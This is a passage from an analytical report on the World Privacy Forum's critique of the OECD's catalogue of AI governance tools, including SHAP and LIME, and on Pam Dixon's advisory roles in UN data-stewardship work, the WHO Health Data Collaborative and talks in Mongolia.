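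The term "off-label" describes the use of the four-fifths rule in a loan program well, but it describes SHAP and LIME poorly. Their inventors designed both to explain AI models, and the official guidance recommends them for that purpose. Kaye and Dixon point out that the Shapley value comes from game theory and now serves "another purpose entirely", but the same is true of much useful mathematics. Their better argument is that the methods often explain complex models badly, though they acknowledge that researchers disagree about this. Some of the researchers they cite warn against careless use of SHAP but defend its value.

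At least two of the 15 entries probably do not belong in the count. Data Shapley, as the OECD describes it, measures how much each source of a model's training data contributed to the model's performance. The OECD describes Beta Shapley as a "data valuation framework" derived from Data Shapley. Neither method shows why a model turned down a particular applicant. *A Comprehensive Study of Shapley Value in Data Analytics* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes uses of the Shapley value throughout data analysis, so a method's name is not enough to show what it does. In Kaye and Dixon's defence, the OECD now says that Data Shapley addresses explainability.

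The counting is also inconsistent. SHAP and LIME each appear twice on the list, once as a tool and once as a metric. AI Fairness 360 and InterpretML (a Microsoft package that includes both SHAP and LIME) also had two catalogue entries each, but Kaye and Dixon count each once. Their link for one of the LIME entries leads to an artificial life simulator, so either the link is wrong or the entry is for different software with the same name.

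None of this changes the figure of seven out of 18, because one disputed entry is enough to count the catalogue among the seven. Without the catalogue, the result would be six out of 17, or 35%. But Kaye and Dixon chose the tools partly to cover different regions, so neither figure is an estimate for AI governance tools in general.

The OECD imports software that is popular with programmers, so SHAP and LIME were almost bound to be in the catalogue. The more serious problem is that in February 2026 the OECD was describing SHAP as "a theoretically sound approach" and LIME as "a powerful tool" without mentioning their limitations. It also listed 18,717 citations for each of SHAP, LIME and Beta Shapley, which is almost certainly a mistake. Kaye and Dixon were right that the catalogue needs better quality control.

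### The form that WPF proposed

Kaye and Dixon drew up a fuller form for organisations that host catalogues. They started from the OECD's 2021 framework and added requirements based on international quality standards, data-protection law and product-safety law. The table compares the form's ten parts with the fields in the OECD's *lime* entry as of March 2026, and with the OECD's other published practices.

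| Part of WPF's form | What it asks for | What the OECD has |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General information | Name, context of use, organisation, country, date | Most of this, but no separate field for context of use |
| 2. Technical specifications | Type of tool, platform, stage of the AI system's life | All three |
| 3. Target audience | Users, policy areas, geographical scope | Users and scope |
| 4. Usability and accessibility | Ease of use, accessibility, resources needed | Skills and people needed |
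| 5. Trustworthiness | Fit with AI principles, ethics, privacy, security | Objectives, but no field for the tool's own privacy or security |
| 6. Performance | Maturity, case studies, user ratings; **added: validity and reliability** | Maturity, use cases and a field called "Validity" |
| 7. Updates | How often the developer updates the tool, and what support there is | A rule for removing old entries |
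| 8. Cost and licence | Price of use and testing, type of licence | Licence and usage rights |
| 9. Data policy | **Added:** what happens to users' data, including any use for training AI | No field |
| 10. Conflicts of interest | **Added:** funding, commercial interests, affiliations | No field |

The OECD's "Validity" field may only give the period for which an entry is valid, since one recent listing carries the label "<1 year". Kaye and Dixon wanted evidence that a tool achieves its purpose, so the field is probably not a concession to WPF. The OECD also says that its categories are largely based on its own 2021 framework.

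The missing conflict-of-interest notice is the easiest gap to fill. The OECD already asks people who submit a tool how they are connected to it, and it could publish their answers so that readers know whether a description came from the seller.

Kaye and Dixon recommend a Plan-Do-Check-Act cycle to establish whether a tool works, since better forms would not do so. A developer or catalogue host decides what the tool should achieve and how to test it, runs the tests, examines the results and the quality of the tests, then publishes the findings and makes improvements. This is sensible for a government's own software but unrealistic for every entry in an open catalogue. A good result for SHAP on one model would also be little evidence that it works on the next. A short warning on well-known methods, with links to the main criticisms, would take far less work and help most readers.

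Kaye and Dixon also urged the OECD to bring governments and other interested groups together to write a best-practice framework for catalogues. They asked the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to recommend a process for developing, evaluating and using the tools themselves.

The catalogue shows little sign of the review's influence. In November 2025 the OECD still listed SHAP, LIME, Data Shapley and Beta Shapley, and the descriptions from early 2026 lack the warnings that would have answered the criticism. The OECD may have discussed WPF's proposals in an expert group, where outsiders would not hear about it.

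### Adviser and reviewer

WPF reviewed the catalogue while advising the OECD. Dixon and Kaye belonged to the expert network, and CSISAC, whose steering committee had included Dixon, helps keep the catalogue up to date. Kaye and Dixon disclose their membership of the network in the biographies at the front of *Risky Analysis*. They do not present it as a possible conflict of interest, although they ask tool publishers to list affiliations that might affect objectivity.

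Kaye and Dixon include the OECD's catalogue among the seven tools and identify every entry they object to, which makes their count easy to check. An organisation trying to protect its access to the OECD would probably have left that list out. The World Privacy Forum may still have had reasons to be gentle, since it may want to be invited back as an adviser and to take part in the further OECD work it recommends. Kaye and Dixon are polite about the OECD's framework, which they say "may become a helpful model", but they oddly follow this with "For example" and the 12 disputed entries.

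Many contributors to OECD work are in a similar position. Company representatives contributed to the same framework and database through Business at OECD's *Implementing the OECD AI Principles*. Companies have a more direct interest than WPF because some sell the kind of products the catalogue lists.

A clearer conflict in *Risky Analysis* involves the Inter-American Development Bank. Cristina Pombo Rivera, who co-ordinates the bank's programme on responsible AI, was one of the four people who reviewed the report before publication, and WPF also interviewed her for it. Kaye and Dixon still included the programme's handbook among the seven tools, but they also praise the programme for not presenting its tools as infallible. Pombo Rivera was well placed to correct factual errors about the bank's work, but a reviewer with no stake in it would have been a better judge of whether the praise was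 fair.

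## Data governance work in UN statistics and at the WHO

In its biographies, *Risky Analysis* also calls Dixon co-chair of the "UN Statistics Data Governance and Legal Frameworks working group" and of the WHO's "Research, Academic, and Technical network". UN records confirm that she had a role in the UN work, but a smaller one than the title implies. The evidence for the WHO post comes mostly from WPF.

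### WPF's place in the UN group

The world's chief statisticians agree on standards for official figures at the UN Statistical Commission. In 2021 the Commission set up a group to develop guidance on data stewardship, which roughly means looking after a government's data so that others can use it well and safely. The Commission's *Working Group on Data Stewardship* page lists 38 national statistics offices, four UN regional commissions and four other partners, including WPF.

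The group divided its work into five workstreams, and WPF leads the one on data governance jointly with Statistics Poland, the Polish statistics office. The UN Statistical Commission's *Update on the workstreams of the Working Group on Data Stewardship* (2023) calls the workstream "Governance and legal frameworks", so this must be the one the biography means. The workstream had 13 other members, 11 of them statistics offices.

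Dixon's title has therefore grown from co-lead of a workstream to co-chair of a working group. WPF could not have chaired the whole group, because the UN Statistical Commission's *Terms of reference of the Working Group on Data Stewardship* (2021) reserve that job for statistics offices. According to the Commission's *Report of the Working Group on Data Stewardship* (2023), the co-chairs in December 2023 were the heads of the Colombian and Polish offices.

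All four outside partners led a workstream, but this was still a substantial role for an organisation with a handful of staff. The UN lists name WPF rather than Dixon, but she appears as a panellist in WPF's *United Nations World Data Forum Webinar*, alongside officials from the statistics offices of Latvia, the Maldives and South Africa.

### When a statistics office may use personal records

Statistics offices often need records that people gave to someone else. To find out whether people who lose their jobs fall ill more often, for example, an office has to obtain employment and hospital records, match them person by person, remove the names and publish only totals. Privacy law can make this difficult, because patients gave the hospital their data for treatment and may have a right to restrict its use or have it deleted. If many of the sickest patients used that right, the published figures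 would be wrong.

Most governments relax privacy rules for official statistics. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, lets member states limit several individual rights where these would seriously impair statistical work. In return, statistical offices must have safeguards, such as using no more personal data than they need and replacing names with codes where possible. They are also not supposed to use the data to make decisions about any particular person.

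In the UN Statistical Commission's *Preliminary results from the Working Group on Data Stewardship* (2022), WPF's workstream argued that these exemptions had unintentionally left statistics offices outside the wider system of data governance, and that data-protection authorities had become the main authorities on data instead. It said that, with hindsight, the offices could have negotiated for a leading role as their governments' data experts. It cited a 2021 survey of European statistics offices, in which all of them worked closely with other agencies on data but none had legal responsibility for stewardship.

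This argument concerns the standing of statistics offices more than anyone's privacy, so it is an unusual cause for a privacy group. It is also overstated as a description of the law in Europe, where the GDPR's safeguards still bind the offices. But statistics offices do face a practical problem, because an office that wants tax or health records has to negotiate with other agencies, and it is in a weak position if it had no part in writing the rules on sharing.

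The workstream compared three countries:

| Country | How it governs the data | Where AI comes in |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | The head of the statistics office has also been the government's chief data steward since 2017 | A 2018 review of algorithms at 14 agencies led to a charter in 2020 that provides for appeals |
| Canada | The statistics office applies ten privacy principles from a national standard | The office issued guidelines on machine learning in 2021, with self-evaluation and peer review |
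| Mauritius | The 2017 data-protection law permits statistical research if security safeguards are in place | A 2018 national strategy recommended an AI council |

The workstream's Canadian case appears to misplace the ten principles. It puts them in section 5 of Canada's Statistics Act, but its note cites section 5 of a Statistics Canada privacy assessment. This weakens the workstream's conclusion that Canada benefited from putting a privacy standard into its statistics law, though Canada's privacy law for companies does contain the standard.

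Data held by companies is harder to deal with, because the exemptions may not clearly cover it. One solution, from New Zealand's statistics office, was to use mobile-phone data that the phone companies had already aggregated and anonymised. The office used it to estimate the hourly population of each suburb, and published its method. Aggregated data protects people well, but an office cannot match it to anyone's hospital record, so it does not help with questions like the one about job loss and illness.

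In 2023 the workstream suggested that statistics offices negotiate global principles for using personal data held by companies. Its precedent was the OECD's 2022 declaration on government access to such data. Dixon had spoken at the declaration's adoption. The declaration's seven principles, which include a legal basis, oversight and redress, apply to access by police and security agencies. The workstream admitted that the OECD talks had been tense and that statistics offices would need quite different principles. A global agreement would probably be even harder to reach, since the OECD's took two years among a much smaller set of governments.

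### Dixon's ideas in the UN papers

The 2023 update clearly reflects Dixon's thinking where it recommends that statistics offices study how countries regulate dangerous chemicals. Under a UN system, countries use common definitions, hazard grades and labels, but each writes its own law. Statistics offices could likewise agree on what data stewardship means and let each country decide how to carry it out. For this passage, the update cites Dixon's March 2022 article on applying global safety models to biometrics, the technology that identifies people by their faces or fingerprints.

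The comparison works for definitions but less well for risk, because a chemical's toxicity varies little between countries, while the danger of a linked database depends heavily on who governs the country and what they want to know.

A broken link in the 2022 paper also contains the path to a folder on a computer with the user name "pamdixon", so at least that part of the text probably passed through Dixon's computer. Together with the article, this is better evidence of a personal contribution than any of the OECD documents provide. But these were background papers by a working group, and the chemical model does not appear in the workstream's plans for 2024.

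Those plans drew more on a 2023 survey of statistics offices. The working group received 113 replies (a 58% response rate). Offices could choose up to five signs of successful data stewardship, and 80% chose more sharing and reuse of data. Only 33% chose a low incidence or impact of privacy breaches. The offices may have seen protecting privacy as a basic duty, but the workstream then turned to collecting good examples of data sharing, such as offices that publish datasets on GitHub. WPF was helping to lead work in which privacy was a condition of sharing data rather than the main aim.

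### AI and the statistical exemptions

AI was a minor topic in the workstream. In 2023 the workstream recommended that statistics offices draw on two sets of ethical principles for AI, the WHO's for health and UNESCO's. The 2024 workplan went slightly further and proposed adding guidance on AI and machine learning to the offices' rules on data.

The exemptions themselves could matter more for AI, because testing a system for bias often requires sensitive data that its operator does not have. For example, a benefits agency might use AI to select claims for fraud checks but not record claimants' ethnicity. A statistics office could match the claims to census answers and find that the system selects 6% of claims from one minority and 2% of all others. It would give the agency only these percentages, so the agency would learn about the gap without learning anyone's ethnicity. If the office also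 had the results of the checks, it could see whether fraud was less common among the selected claims from the minority, which would suggest that the system selects that minority's claims too readily.

It is less clear whether the exemptions would cover this. Measuring how a whole benefits system treats different groups looks like ordinary statistics, but auditing one agency's software is closer to enforcement, and people who answered a census may not expect their answers to be used for that. The office also could not help a particular claimant, because it is not allowed to use the data for individual decisions. Developers could also test for bias in the EU, where the AI Act allows those building high-risk systems to use sensitive data to detect and correct it under strict conditions.

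WPF's UN work also seems to have helped its own AI research. Kaye and Dixon list Ian Rutherford, a statistician at the UN Statistics Division, among the sources for *Risky Analysis*.

### The UN role since 2024

In August 2026 the working group's page still listed WPF as a co-lead, so the role is formally current. But the page's newest documents date from March 2024, and they do not include the ethical guidelines or the online "observatory" of good practice that the workstream had planned for 2024. The group was due to report again in March 2026, but the UN Statistical Commission's *Provisional agenda and annotations* (2025) does not list its report. The Commission now expects a report in February 2027, which suggests that the group has been quiet but still exists.

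The UN Statistical Commission has since created another group with a confusingly similar name, the Working Group on Data Governance. The Commission's *Report on the fifty-sixth session* (2025) records its support for the group. Dixon's undated OECD profile lists her as co-chair of "a UN Statistical Commission Data Governance working group". This more likely means WPF's workstream than the new group, since Dixon was already using a similar title in 2023.

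WPF's workstream was working towards a glossary of data governance terms and an inventory of national laws, according to the UN Statistical Commission's *Report of the Working Group on Data Stewardship* (2022). In February 2025, the UN Statistics Division's *Data Governance* (2025) still listed "no agreed definition" among the problems in the field. The new group is now preparing its own glossary, according to the UN Statistical Commission's *Report on the fifty-seventh session* (2026).

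Two other UN groups cover related subjects. One, hosted by Rwanda's statistics office, deals with preparing official statistics for use with AI, and the Commission backed it in March 2026. The other belongs to the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD) and has 27 governments and 27 non-governmental members, according to the CSTD's *Terms of Reference* (2025). WPF's place in the data stewardship group does not give it a seat in either.

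### The Health Data Collaborative

Dixon's WHO role is in the Health Data Collaborative, a partnership of governments, international agencies, donors and researchers that has worked since 2016 to improve countries' health data. The WHO hosts its secretariat. The Collaborative has working groups on particular subjects, and constituencies that give different kinds of members, such as researchers, their own representatives.

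The World Privacy Forum's *WHO Health Data Collaborative Meeting* says that WPF co-chairs the Research, Academia and Technical constituency with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Dixon's biographies call it either a network or a working group. "Constituency" is the most informative term because it implies representing other organisations, whereas chairing a working group would suggest responsibility for a technical subject.

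The dates are uncertain. WPF describes a meeting with officials from Kenya, Malawi, Cameroon, Botswana and Nepal. This may be the late 2022 gathering that Transform Health, a coalition that campaigns for better rules on health data, called the first in-person meeting of the Collaborative's stakeholder representatives since the pandemic began. WPF claimed the role in December 2023. The role may have changed since then, because in January 2025 the US government began leaving the WHO and told CDC staff to stop working with it.

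The biographies name no guideline or report from the constituency. In February 2026 the WHO's own Executive Board had an agenda item covering rules for data, digital health and AI together, according to Transform Health's *A critical moment for global action on health data governance*. Governments sit on that board, and co-chairing a constituency of the Collaborative does not give anyone a vote on it.

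### The talks in Mongolia

Dixon was due to give a series of talks, mainly on AI, in Ulaanbaatar, Mongolia's capital, in April 2024. The World Privacy Forum announced in a notice listed under its *AI Governance* that she would speak twice at the government's national consultation on e-health, once on AI in health care and once on big data. Later that week she was to speak to the digital ministry about AI governance and privacy, and to the National Human Rights Commission about AI governance tools, which *Risky Analysis* had covered four months earlier.

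WPF describes these as invitations to speak in Mongolia and does not mention the WHO or the UN in its notice. Mongolia's statistics office belongs to the data stewardship group, which may have helped Dixon make contacts there, but WPF does not say so. The human rights commission was a promising audience for the report's criticisms because it may have to judge whether a government AI system has treated someone unfairly. WPF published the notice on 5 April, before the talks, so it is evidence of what Dixon planned to discuss but not of how Mongolian officials responded.
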